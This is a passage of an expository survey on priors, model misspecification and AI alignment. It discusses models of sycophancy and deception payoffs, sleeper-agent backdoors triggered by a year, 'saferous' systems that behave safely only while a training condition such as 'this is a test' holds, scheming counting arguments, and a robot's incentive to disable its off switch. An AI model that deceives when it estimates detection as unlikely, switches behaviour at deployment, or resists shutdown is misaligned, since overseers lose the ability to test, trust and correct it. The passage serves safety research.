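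That paper suggests that one model's choices may combine several rankings. Suppose a model ranks three outcomes, from best to worst, as x, y, z a third of the time, as y, z, x another third, and as z, x, y the remaining third. It will then choose x over y two thirds of the time, and likewise y over z and z over x. No single utility function can reproduce those majorities.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) studies the use of language models to estimate a person's preferences from a description. If a model's estimates came from one stable utility in dollars, the difference between its values for two offers would match the compensation it gives when prompted to compare them directly. The estimates were not consistent in this way. Because they concern other people's preferences, they are only indirect evidence about the models' own.

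Even when a model ranks outcomes consistently, the ranking may not affect how it does its work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models, and these predicted 94.4% of further choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told each model that if its work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

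Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, because the judges preferred work written after an explicit appeal for effort 76.8% of the time. The promised outcome could still matter in some cases. When the sponsor was going to fund something plainly harmful, the judges preferred the work to work done with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time.

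Mazeika and colleagues had found a closer link between utilities and behaviour when a model chose an outcome in its own words, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The two results are compatible, because naming a favourite is much more like answering the original questions than writing a better essay is. Neither experiment involved a long task in which the model's choices had real consequences.

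## When does more data correct a wrong prior?

More data can correct a wrong prior if the learner gave the truth some probability at the start. In the four-agent example, two of the agents had a Beta(1, 19) prior, which gives an event a 5% chance of occurring. Suppose the event really occurs in 80% of trials. After n trials with a typical number of occurrences, these agents expect the next one with probability

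(1 + 0.8n) / (20 + n)

This reaches one half at n = 30. The table compares them with agents that have a uniform prior and agents that have a Beta(100, 1900) prior, which also has a mean of 5% but has nearly all its probability close to that figure.

| Trials | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 19) | Beta(100, 1900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 30 | 78% | 50% | 6% |
| 300 | 80% | 75% | 15% |
| 3,000 | 80% | 80% | 50% |

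The number of trials an agent needs also depends on its utilities. If a mistake is three times as bad as a success is good, acting is worthwhile only when the probability of success is above 75%. The agent with the uniform prior would start acting after about 10 typical trials, and the one with the Beta(1, 19) prior after about 280.

In a model with a fixed number of unknown quantities, enough data will normally overcome the prior if the prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the truth and different answers to the question would make different data likely. The first condition refers to neighbourhoods because a continuous prior such as Beta(1, 19) gives any single exact frequency a probability of zero. The second condition fails if, for example, an agent has independent priors for two machines and watches only the first, since even a million trials would teach it nothing about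 the other machine.

A very low prior probability usually causes only a modest delay, because the evidence from successive observations multiplies. For example, if the prior probability that a coin is two-headed is one in a million, it takes 20 heads in a row to make that as probable as the coin being fair. Lowering the prior to one in a billion raises the number needed only to 30.

More data cannot correct a prior probability of exactly zero, because zero times any likelihood is still zero. The person who was sure that the magician's coin had two heads or two tails can never conclude that it is fair. If it lands heads and then tails, both of their hypotheses have a likelihood of zero, and Bayes' rule requires dividing zero by zero.

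### Settling on the closest hypothesis

Most learners with a misspecified model class get no such warning. In 1966, R. H. Berk showed that, under certain conditions, their posterior concentrates on the hypothesis with the lowest KL divergence from the truth. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, points out that more data reduce the influence of the prior but generally don't correct a misspecified model.

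Suppose a coin is fair, but a learner considers only two hypotheses, a 30% and a 60% chance of heads, and initially gives them equal probability. The KL divergence from the truth is about 0.087 for 30% and 0.020 for 60%, so the learner should settle on 60%. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 2, and each tail multiplies them by 4/7. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the odds are (8/7)⁵⁰, or about 800 to 1.

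Someone offers the learner a bet that wins 1 dollar on heads and loses 1.25 dollars on tails. The learner expects to gain about 10 cents per toss and accepts, but actually loses 12.5 cents per toss on average. Further tosses only make the learner more confident, and after 100 heads in 200 tosses, the odds are about 630,000 to 1.

Someone who checked the favoured hypothesis against the data would notice the problem. A coin with a 60% chance of heads should land heads about 600 times in 1,000 tosses, give or take 15, so 500 heads would be very surprising. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, so it still favours 60% over 30%, because 500 heads would be even more surprising if the chance were 30%.

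The closest hypothesis doesn't always lead to the best decision either. A learner who believed the chance was 30% would refuse the bet and lose nothing. But if tails cost only 80 cents, the bet would be worth taking, and the learner who believed the chance was 60% would do better.

A misspecified learner can also converge to the right value but understate or overstate its uncertainty. Suppose a faulty sensor records every toss twice, and the learner assumes that the records are independent. With enough tosses, its estimate will approach the true frequency, but its 95% intervals will be too narrow by a factor of √2 and will contain the truth only about 83% of the time. More tosses make the intervals narrower without raising that percentage. Jewson describes the general result that the spread of a misspecified posterior no longer matches how much the estimate would vary between data sets.

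### Failing to find the closest hypothesis

Theorems that guarantee convergence to the closest hypothesis when none is true require stronger conditions than theorems for a correctly specified model. Grünwald and van Ommen found a simple problem in which a Bayesian learner seems not to converge (*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, 2014; final version 2017).

They generated an outcome from four variables plus random noise, and gave the learner 50 variables to choose from. They also gave each data point a 50% chance of being replaced by an "easy" one, where every variable and the outcome were zero. The learner used the standard linear model, which assumes that the noise is equally large everywhere. That assumption was false because the easy points had no noise. But the model class contained the correct formula for the average outcome, so the learner could in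 principle have predicted as well as anyone.

Instead, as the data accumulated, the posterior moved to models with more and more variables, and the predictions were poor. The learner recovered only at very large sample sizes, and it needed more data with 100 variables than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen infer, but did not prove, that with infinitely many variables it might never recover. When the noise really was equal everywhere, the same learner did very well, and the extra variables made no difference.

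The easy points caused the problem, even though the correct formula fits them exactly. In a related example with curves fitted to 100 points, Bayes' rule predicted much better without the easy half of the data. A likely explanation is that many complicated curves can have the same value at zero but differ elsewhere. Their average then imitates the real pattern of noise, which no single curve in the model class can do. This average has a low log loss but predicts the outcome with large squared errors.

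The repair gives the data less weight. Grünwald and van Ommen use

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

where η, the learning rate, is usually below 1. (The cold posteriors of neural networks go in the opposite direction.) Their method, SafeBayes, tries a range of values and keeps the one with which the posterior best predicted each data point from those before it. It scores the individual hypotheses in the posterior rather than their average, so a misleading average cannot earn a good score. In the curve example it chose an η of about 0.4.

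SafeBayes needed about twice as many data points to reach the same accuracy as in the correctly specified problem, which is expected when half the points carry little information. It was only slightly worse than standard Bayes when the model was correct. Grünwald and van Ommen call their test problem "evilly chosen" and say it is unclear how often real data cause the same failure.

### Questions the data never answer

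A learner can also fail when its model class contains a good hypothesis. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) compared Bayesian neural networks with ordinary ones, which use only the most probable setting of the weights. On normal test photographs from CIFAR-10, a Bayesian network was over five percentage points more accurate. On the most heavily pixelated versions, its accuracy was 44%, against 69% for the ordinary network.

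The simplest example of the cause is images of handwritten digits, which always have black corners. A black pixel has the value zero, so the weights attached to the corner pixels never affect a prediction during training. The posterior for these weights equals their prior, however many digits the network is trained on. If noise brightens the corners of a new image, the Bayesian network multiplies the noise by weights drawn at random from the prior. With 100 corner pixels of brightness 1 and a prior standard deviation of 0.1 for each weight, the total effect on a unit has a standard deviation of 1. Ordinary training pushes the unused weights to zero, where the prior is highest, so the noise has no effect.

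Izmailov and colleagues show that the same thing can happen with any linear dependency among the inputs, such as two pixels that are always equal. More training data with the same dependency would not help. They improved the results with a new prior that keeps weights close to zero in directions where the training images don't vary. Using this prior still means assuming that whatever appears in those directions later will be irrelevant.

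People who rely on a model's predictions can have a similar problem. In the examples from Nyberg and colleagues, a prediction depended on both how much treatment past patients had received and how well it worked. If later predictions also reflect only the combined effect, seeing more of them won't help the user separate the two.

### When actions determine the data

In the four-agent example, the agents saw the result of every trial. Suppose instead that they see it only when they act. An agent with the Beta(1, 19) prior and L = 1 that considers only its next decision will abstain, see no result, and so keep abstaining forever, even if the event occurs 80% of the time. Its prior doesn't rule out that rate, and seeing the results of about 30 trials would be enough to make it act.

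Such an agent could escape by experimenting occasionally. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, show that an agent with a misspecified model class may stay wrong even if it experiments all the time, because its actions determine which hypothesis is closest to the truth. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the agent's strategy is best given its beliefs, and it believes only the hypotheses that best fit the data this strategy produces. KL divergence measures the fit, with each action weighted by how often the agent takes it. They prove that if an agent's behaviour stabilises, it does so at such an equilibrium.

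In one example, an instructor sees a student perform, praises or criticises the performance, and then sees the student perform again. The two performances are independent, so feedback has no effect. After an unusually good performance, the next is usually worse just because most performances are closer to average. The instructor doesn't know this and assumes that, apart from random noise, any change is due to the feedback.

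Suppose the instructor starts by praising every above-average performance and criticising the rest. Praised students then do worse by 0.8 standard deviations on average, and criticised students improve by the same amount. The instructor concludes that criticism works better and begins to criticise some slightly above-average performances. This shift stops because criticising a better performance does more harm to the instructor's reputation.

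If criticising a performance damages the instructor's reputation by 2 for each standard deviation it is above average, then in equilibrium the instructor criticises every performance less than 0.88 standard deviations above average, or about 81% of students. The instructor now praises only the best students, who then do worse by an average of 1.43, while criticised students improve by an average of 0.33. The apparent advantage of criticism has grown from 1.6 to 1.76, which equals the damage from criticising a performance at 0.88. The instructor uses both kinds of feedback indefinitely and never learns that neither has any effect.

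### Sycophancy and deception in *Epistemic Traps*

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply this theory to language models. They start with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. A model can either agree or correct the user, and earns a reward with probability p_S for agreeing and p_H for correcting. The model is assumed to think that these probabilities add up to 1, so it believes that agreeing is rewarded with some probability θ and correcting with probability 1 − θ. If it agrees in a fraction π of cases, the best-fitting value is

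θ* = πp_S + (1 − π)(1 − p_H)

and the model prefers to agree when θ* is above one half.

Suppose agreeing with the user is rewarded with probability p_S = 0.6 and correcting the user with probability p_H = 0.8, so honesty is rewarded more often. A model that always agrees learns θ* = 0.6 and infers that correcting would be rewarded only 40% of the time, so it keeps agreeing. A model that always corrects learns θ* = 0.2 and keeps correcting, so both habits are equilibria. If instead p_S is 0.2 and p_H is 0.4, each habit looks worse than the alternative once the model has adopted it, so the model switches back and forth. Honesty is the only possible long-run outcome when p_H is above one half and p_S is below it. Xu and colleagues explain hallucination in the same way, with fluent falsehoods in place of agreement.

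In Xu and colleagues' model of deception, honesty always earns 10 points, while deception earns 100 if it succeeds and loses 100 if detected. Deception is therefore worthwhile only if the probability of detection is below 45%. The agent's prior restricts its estimate of that probability to a fixed range. If the range is 0 to 10%, the agent will continue to deceive even if it is caught every time, because its estimate can never rise above 10%. If the range is 90% to 100%, it will always be honest, even if nobody ever checks. Xu and colleagues conclude that an agent's priors, rather than the size of its rewards, determine whether it is safe.

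Their own formula does not support such a sharp contrast, because the 45% threshold depends on the payoffs. If the penalty for detection were 1,000 points instead of 100, the threshold would be about 8%. The overconfident agent, which has learned to expect a 10% risk of detection, would then calculate an expected value of −10 for deception and stop deceiving. If successful deception earned 10,000 points instead of 100, the pessimistic agent could deceive too, because even a 10% chance of success would be worth the risk.

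The researchers tested both models on six language models, including DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. The experiments left the weights unchanged, so each language model could learn only from its ten most recent choices and rewards, which were included in its prompt. In the first experiment, users made false claims, such as that the earth is flat, and the researchers varied the two reward probabilities. "High" and "low" in the table mean above and below one half.

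| Reward for agreeing | Reward for correcting | Prediction of *Epistemic Traps* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | always corrects | almost no agreement |
| High | Low | always agrees | almost complete agreement |
| High | High | either habit can last | large differences between runs |
| Low | Low | switches back and forth | most frequent switching |

The results match the predictions, but the experiment varied only the rewards, so it can't show that rewards matter less than priors. It also doesn't show that the models confuse agreement with honesty in the way the theory assumes. A model that tracked the two reward rates separately would behave the same way in the first two rows. In the other two, a model that simply repeated whatever was just rewarded and switched after a failure would also produce long runs when both rewards are common and frequent switching when both are rare.

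A better test would give a model a history in which the two explanations lead to different choices. Suppose it has agreed with the user 90 times and been rewarded 54 times, and corrected the user 10 times and been rewarded 8 times. If it assumes that the two reward probabilities add up to 1, the best fit is θ* = 0.56 and it should keep agreeing. If it estimates them separately, it should switch to correcting, which was rewarded 80% of the time, compared with 60% for agreeing.

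The second experiment used the deception game with detection probabilities from 0 to 100%, and the researchers gave the models different "priors" through the system prompt. Models with the overconfident prompt nearly always chose deception, even when detection was certain, and those with the pessimistic prompt almost never did. But the overconfident prompt included an instruction to put the risk below 10% and the line "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". The pessimistic prompt also made safety the model's highest priority, which is an instruction about utilities. The results are good evidence that the models follow instructions, but they reveal little about the priors the models acquired in training. The payoffs also stayed the same, so the experiment could not compare the influence of priors with that of rewards.

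A third group of models was prompted to estimate the risk from experience, within limits of 10% and 60%. These models deceived less as the risk rose but often didn't stop completely when it passed 45%. Xu and colleagues attribute this to beliefs that still allow for optimism. Short memory may also explain this, because after ten honest choices in a row, a model has no evidence left in its memory that deception is risky.

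### Possible remedies

The most direct remedy is a wider model class. If the learner with the biased-coin hypotheses had given a fair coin a prior probability of just 1% and the 60% hypothesis the other 99%, the two would be equally probable after about 225 typical tosses. Statisticians often replace the normal distribution with one that gives extreme errors more probability, so that a single outlier can't move the estimate far. But a wider class helps only if the added models include what the original class lacked. Grünwald and van Ommen's learner did worse with more variables because none of the added models had the right pattern of noise. Jewson adds that even very complex models may be misspecified, and that flexible ones can be hard to interpret and take a lot of computation.

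Tempered updating, which includes SafeBayes, makes a learner less confident but doesn't give it new hypotheses. With η = 0.4, the odds of 800 to 1 in the coin example drop to about 14 to 1, but they still favour 60% and still grow with every hundred tosses. Tempering also slows the correction of a wrong prior. With η = 1/2, the Beta(1, 19) agent needs 60 typical trials instead of 30 to reach a probability of one half. But η = 1/2 is exactly right for the sensor that records everything twice.

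Jewson also describes methods that replace the likelihood with a loss chosen for the task. In the coin example, we could score each hypothesis by the money someone would lose by following it. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, following the 60% hypothesis would have lost $12.50, and following the 30% hypothesis would have lost nothing. A posterior proportional to prior × exp(−loss) favours 30% by about 270,000 to 1, so the learner stops betting, but this conclusion is useful only for that bet. The learner's confidence also depends on the unit of loss, since counting in cents would multiply the exponent by 100, so someone has to choose a suitable scale.

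Sensitivity analysis repeats a calculation with other priors or models to check whether the conclusion depends on questionable assumptions. The Beta(1, 1) and Beta(1, 19) priors still disagree widely after three occurrences in three trials, so those data don't settle the question. After 3,000 typical trials, the two differ by less than a percentage point. According to Jewson, analysts often try only the alternatives that come to mind. A more formal approach considers every prior or model within a certain distance of the original, but few analysts do this for models. Agreement can also be misleading if all the alternatives share the same mistake. In the coin example, every prior that gives both hypotheses some weight will end up favouring 60%.

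A learner can keep a set of priors and update each of them, instead of choosing one prior and checking it afterwards. A reader commenting on *Advantages and Disadvantages of Bayesian Learning* argues that real problems require imprecise priors of some kind, because a full prior over 32 bits consists of about four billion probabilities. If the set contains every Beta(1, b) prior with b from 1 to 19, then after three occurrences in three trials, the predicted probability of another occurrence ranges from 17% to 80%. After 30 trials in which the event occurs at its true rate of 80%, the range is 50% to 78%.

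The learner still has to decide which priors belong in the set. If it included every possible Beta prior, the range would remain 0 to 100% however much data arrived. It also needs a rule for when different priors lead to different decisions. A cautious rule is to act only if acting is the better choice under every prior in the set. With L = 1, an agent using this rule would start acting after about 30 typical trials if it saw every trial, but would never start if it saw results only when it acted.

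## Why would a wrong prior make a system unsafe and not merely less accurate?

A system with a wrong prior needs more data and makes more mistakes. Both cost its developers money, so they have good reason to improve the prior whether or not they care about safety. If a wrong prior has no other effects, safety researchers can leave the problem to the developers.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, pointed out in 2020 that people would build both well-behaved and badly behaved systems from the same neural networks, so a wrong prior that they all share need not make anyone less safe. It becomes a safety problem only if it hurts the well-behaved systems more, and he argued that it does.

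Christiano's argument starts by distinguishing questions whose answers people can check from those whose answers they can't. A company can check a sales forecast by waiting a month, but it may never find out whether a product made its customers' lives better. If people train a network by grading its answers, it can score well either by giving true answers or by giving whatever will look best to the graders. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, an explanatory post about his ideas, pleasing the graders may be a much simpler policy because it involves only things they can verify. A prior that favours simple functions would then favour that policy.

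Suppose two agents use the same network, which is right 95% of the time on questions people can check and 60% of the time on the others. One agent only tries to increase a bank balance and needs only the answers people can check, while the other tries to make customers better off and needs both kinds. Commercial pressure leads developers to improve the network where they can measure its errors, so the 95% rises to 99% while the 60% stays the same. This widens the gap between the two agents, and competition will favour the one with the simpler goal.

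I made up these percentages, and the argument fails if better training improves both kinds of answer equally. Christiano was unsure how serious the problem would be in practice, but he thought there was a reasonable chance it would matter.

### Reasoning agents inside the universal prior

Christiano's other, stranger argument starts from the fact that the universal prior gives weight to every program, including some that contain another, better prior instead of describing the world directly. If a programming language made us type every character ten times, a 1,000-character description of the data would take 10,000 characters. It would be shorter to first write an interpreter for a sensible language. A 100-character interpreter would take 1,000 characters, and the description could then be given in the sensible language, for a total of 2,000.

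Christiano thinks something similar would happen in any ordinary programming language, because choosing programs at random is a poor way to form expectations. A reasoning agent could do better before seeing any data, for example by ignoring worlds in which nobody exists to make predictions. Perhaps a short program can produce such an agent, say by simulating a simple universe in which intelligent life evolves. The agent's predictions could then get more weight than a direct description of our world.

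An agent with almost any long-term goal might have a reason to predict well until its predictions matter most. Suppose programs containing such agents have 1,024 times the weight of the direct description. Both predict perfectly until one important question, when the agents give a false answer with complete certainty. The universal prior then gives the true answer a probability of 1 in 1,025. The agents lose all their weight, but only after the true answer is known.

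The universal prior has lost only about 10 bits through this, so its mathematical guarantee still holds. But the guarantee limits total log loss, not the harm one wrong answer can do. A single wrong answer about whether a reactor design is safe may be enough to cause serious harm. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* acknowledges that its own guarantee has the same limitation, since it covers only log loss and many real decisions require committing to a single action.

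One objection is that nobody can compute the universal prior, and no real network could simulate a universe in which life evolves. A prior that also penalised slow programs would give such simulations very little weight. Another objection is that the agents would need to work out whose data they were predicting, and the extra information might cancel their advantage. A defender of the argument can answer that a direct description also has to locate our data within its world. This dispute is hard to settle because no experiment can test it directly. Christiano expected most people to find the setting too odd to take seriously.

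His more practical worry is that training could produce a goal-directed system inside an ordinary network, because such a system predicts better than the network's own crude prior. He thinks such a system has an advantage only because its prior is better than the network's, so the remedy is to give the network a better prior from the start.

### Safe, or safe only while a condition holds

A prior can cause the same trouble even if it contains no agents. Ebtekar and colleagues define "saferous" as "safe while E, dangerous otherwise", where E is any condition that holds throughout training and stops holding when people start using the system. Safe and saferous answers are identical during training, so developers who train a system on safe answers have trained it equally well on saferous ones. The example adapts the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", a colour that is green until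 some future date and blue afterwards, which means that every green emerald seen so far is also grue.

Each training example is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the training data never change the odds between them. If the odds start at 1,000 to 1 that the system is safe and not saferous, they are still 1,000 to 1 after a million safe answers. Suppose that using the system after E ends gains 1 if it is safe and loses 10,000 if it is saferous. The expected utility is then (1,000 − 10,000)/1,001, or about −9. A prediction of "safe" has a 99.9% chance of being right, yet nobody should use the system. An error in the prior that hardly affects accuracy can therefore change whether we should use the system.

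A long record of good behaviour is evidence against some rules for switching to bad behaviour, because under the universal prior, a simple pattern that has lasted longer is generally less likely to break at the next step. But the record is not evidence against a rule that triggers the switch when a visible sign, such as access to real money, first appears, because that rule is as short after ten million tests as after ten.

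Ebtekar and colleagues note that most jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, fit this pattern. The prompt introduces a condition that was missing from the safety training. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built this pattern into language models by training them to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior, especially in the largest models. The experiment shows that networks can learn saferous policies and keep them, but because the researchers trained this one in deliberately, it tells us little about how often ordinary training would produce one.

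Ebtekar and colleagues suggest a way to tell when better engineering would fix a bad prior. For example, image classifiers sometimes distinguish water birds from land birds by the water in the background. If an ideal predictor with the same information would avoid this mistake, a better general algorithm may avoid it too. If the ideal predictor would also make the mistake, no improvement to the algorithm will help, and developers have to supply the missing data or assumptions. Nobody can run the ideal predictor, so developers would have to estimate what it would do.

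### Experiments on goal misgeneralization

In goal misgeneralization, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend, even though its training reward was correct. In the best-known experiments, from 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

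In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When the researchers then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it generally went to the gem. Finding the yellow thing and finding the line had earned the same reward in training, so the agent's inductive bias must have determined which goal it learned.

Putting the CoinRun coin in random places in a few percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. But to do this, a designer has to know which coincidence in the training data matters. The agents were small, and "goal" here describes only their behavior, since the experiments don't show that they represented a goal internally.

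Rohin Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in a language model the same year. Their prompt contained worked examples in which the model had to ask for the values of unknown quantities before evaluating an expression. When an expression had no unknowns, the model still asked a question before evaluating it.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), by Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, tests whether a different training objective helps. If the intended goal and a substitute lead to different behaviour in only 1 of 10,000 training levels, an agent that pursues the substitute loses at most a ten-thousandth of the average reward, so training on average reward hardly discourages it. Minimax regret, the rule that Dominitz and Manski recommend, instead minimizes the agent's largest regret on any level. In simple grid worlds, training methods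 based on regret were more robust than ordinary training on random levels, though they did not always find the right policy. These methods can only help if the training program can generate levels where the two goals lead to different behaviour.

Emergent misalignment also depends on how broadly a network extends a pattern, but it follows training on bad examples, whereas goal misgeneralization can occur even when nothing in the training data is wrong.

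### How many goals fit the training data?

In a 2023 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the risk of scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training to gain power later. One of his arguments is based on counting possible goals. A system with almost any ambitious long-term goal could decide to behave well during training to protect that goal from being changed, but far fewer goals are the ones its designers intended. A schemer therefore seems likely unless something in training favours the intended goals.

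Carlsmith didn't think this settled the matter. He relied on a looser version of the argument, that scheming deserves substantial probability because it could arise in many ways. He put the probability at about 25% for goal-directed systems trained with standard methods and sophisticated enough to scheme. He also considered an argument from simplicity. If almost any long-term goal is enough to motivate scheming, training could select a very simple one, perhaps simpler than the intended goal. He thought this advantage was probably small, and noted that a schemer has to spend computation on planning its deception.

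Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that counting arguments provide no evidence that AI systems will scheme. Neural networks generalise well, even though far more functions fit the training data and fail on new cases than fit the data and succeed. The same reasoning would wrongly predict that networks never generalise. Belrose and Pope put the probability of scheming arising by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less. They also doubted that a network has a separate slot that training could fill with one goal or another.

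Counting the goals a network could learn, and finding that most of them lead to scheming, proves nothing by itself, because it assumes a uniform prior and neural networks don't have one. A defender of the counting argument can answer that we should weight the possible goals by the network's own prior. The result then depends on what that prior is. Suppose one intended goal takes 20 bits to specify and 1,000 scheming goals take 30 bits each. If each extra bit halves a goal's prior probability, the scheming goals together are about as likely as the intended one.

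| Prior over goals | Probability of a scheming goal |
|---|---|
| All goals are equally probable | 99.9% |
| Each extra bit halves the probability | 49% |
| The same, but scheming takes 10 more bits for the planning | 0.1% |
| Each extra bit halves the probability, but the intended goal takes 40 bits | over 99.99% |

These numbers are arbitrary, but small changes to them produce conclusions across the whole range of the dispute. Mingard and colleagues could estimate a network's prior over functions of seven binary inputs, but nobody has a comparable estimate of a large model's prior over goals, or even an agreed way to measure the length of a goal.

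The success of neural networks on new data also supports Belrose and Pope less than it seems to, because the new data mostly resembles the training data. A schemer would behave as well on such data as a safe system would, so good results there don't show how probable schemers are.

### Giving the system a human prior

Christiano's proposed remedy, "Learning the prior", tries to replace a network's prior with the one people would use. Suppose we have a huge set of harvest records from places no warmer than 25 degrees and want to predict harvests at 30 degrees. A network trained on the records would extrapolate according to its own inductive bias. Nobody can read all the records, so we can't ask a person to learn from them and predict the harvests.

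Instead, the system searches for a text Z containing useful facts and rules of thumb. People look at examples of such texts and judge how believable each one is. They also predict individual harvests on the assumption that a given text is true. Networks learn to imitate both kinds of judgment, and the system looks for the text with the highest score:

log prior(Z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, Z)

where xᵢ describes the conditions of a harvest and yᵢ is its size. People then use the winning text to predict a random sample of the hot-weather harvests, and another network imitates them on the rest. No network has to extrapolate from cool places to hot ones, because each one only answers questions like those that people have already answered.

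One candidate text might state that harvests grow with temperature, and another that they grow up to about 25 degrees and then shrink. Both fit the old records equally well, so if people find the second text 20 times as believable, it wins because of their prior.

The main difficulty is Z. If it is a few pages long, the system can't do much better than a person who has read those pages. Christiano considered making it as large as a library, with an AI system summarising it or debating its contents, but then nobody can judge whether all of it is believable. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes Christiano's later view that Z would need to reflect the structure of the ordinary network, and a similar view from the researcher Geoffrey Irving, who thinks Z may end up being the network's weights. People would then need a way to understand those weights, which is the problem interpretability research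 already faces. Beth Barnes, who also worked on the idea, said that no version so far seemed likely to work. It is also unclear whether the system should use one best text or a full posterior over many.

Even with a good Z, the networks that imitate people could have goals of their own and imitate people only while doing so serves those goals. The method creates no incentive for a network to generalise differently from people, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will generalise as they do.

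### Keeping every plausible hypothesis

Another approach is to act cautiously while several hypotheses remain plausible. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would answer questions with probabilities based on those theories. The Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail for an AI agent by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high.

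A simple guardrail would average the risk over the theories. Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the chance that an action causes harm is 0% under the first, 0.1% under the second and 50% under the third. The average risk is about 0.5%, so a guardrail with a limit of 1% would allow the action. A more cautious guardrail would block any action whose risk exceeds the limit under any sufficiently plausible theory. If "sufficiently plausible" means at least a hundredth as probable as the leading theory, this guardrail would block the action because of the third theory. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, a 2024 paper by Bengio, Cohen and others, derives bounds on the risk of harm by searching for cautious but plausible theories in this way.

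This would help with a dangerous agent, provided the guardrail hadn't ruled that possibility out. At odds of 1,000 to 1, a rule that included every theory at least one ten-thousandth as probable as the leading one would block the agent's dangerous actions once E no longer held. It might also block nearly everything else, since a large enough set of theories will usually contain one that predicts disaster. Raising the threshold makes the agent more useful but could exclude the true theory. Someone also has to define harm and choose the acceptable risk, so the guardrail needs the right utilities too.

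Bengio and colleagues want a training objective with a single best solution, so that more computing power brings the system closer to the correct probabilities. They contrast this with evidence that current systems can become more likely to deceive with more training computation. To keep its predictions from influencing events, the system could answer as if it did not exist or had no effect on the world.

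But the single best solution depends on the prior over theories. If that prior is wrong, more computation brings the system closer to the wrong posterior, as it does for a network trained on badly simulated tables. Bengio and colleagues argue that their prior will favour honest theories with no hidden agenda. Christiano denies something close to this in his argument about the universal prior, so the proposal also depends on who is right.

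### Testing on requirements the system has not seen

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes measuring whether a system's good behaviour extends beyond the requirements its developers trained it on. It doesn't try to find the right prior. Each requirement consists of a loss function, a source of examples and a maximum acceptable loss. Developers draw some requirements at random for training and keep others for testing, much as they already do with examples.

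Setting a separate limit for each requirement prevents small improvements from hiding a serious failure. Suppose a new driving model imitates people better on ordinary roads, lowering its loss there by 0.01, but its loss in rare hazards rises by 1. If hazards make up 1 in 10,000 situations, the average loss falls by about 0.0099. The new model still fails if there is a separate limit for hazards.

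The paper proves how many tests are enough for a given level of confidence. Let losses run from 0 to 1, and suppose we want to rule out a system that exceeds the limit by more than γ on more than a fraction ε of all requirements. It is enough to test

2 ln(1/δ)/ε requirements, with ln 2/(2γ²) examples of each

rounding both numbers up. A system that bad then passes every test with a probability of at most δ. For ε = 1%, γ = 0.1 and δ = 5%, this means 600 requirements with 35 examples each, or 21,000 examples. To lower ε to 0.01%, we would need about 60,000 requirements.

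This result doesn't depend on the system's architecture or prior, which is a considerable advantage over arguments about which goals are simplest. However, developers must choose the system before they see the test results. If they use the results to improve it, they need fresh requirements for the next test.

The guarantee also covers only requirements from the same distribution. If E is something the tests vary, such as the language or length of a prompt, enough tests will probably reveal a saferous system. If E is "this is a test", no number of tests will reveal it, because E is true in all of them. A system that fails only 0.5% of requirements could still be catastrophic if it fails the most important ones.

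Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua train models by repeatedly giving more weight to the requirements that a model fails, then choose at random among the resulting models each time they use the system. They prove that this satisfies all the training requirements on average, provided some model could satisfy them all by a margin and ordinary training can get close enough to the best model at each step. They leave open how many training requirements a system needs before it will satisfy unseen ones, which again depends on its inductive bias. They also suggest using an AI agent to write the requirements, but warn that it could have the same blind spots as the system it tests.

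## Does uncertainty about the utility protect against getting it wrong?

The guardrail in the Scientist AI proposal would take several theories of the world into account, but someone would still have to define harm for it. In an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the system is also uncertain about the utility. It starts with a prior over what people might want, learns more from what they do and say, and aims only to satisfy those wishes.

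The best-known safety argument for uncertainty about the utility comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. A robot with a fixed utility has a reason to disable the switch, because the robot can't achieve anything once it is off. If the robot is unsure what the person wants, it has a reason to keep the switch, because the person's decision is evidence about whether the action is good.

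### The off-switch game in numbers

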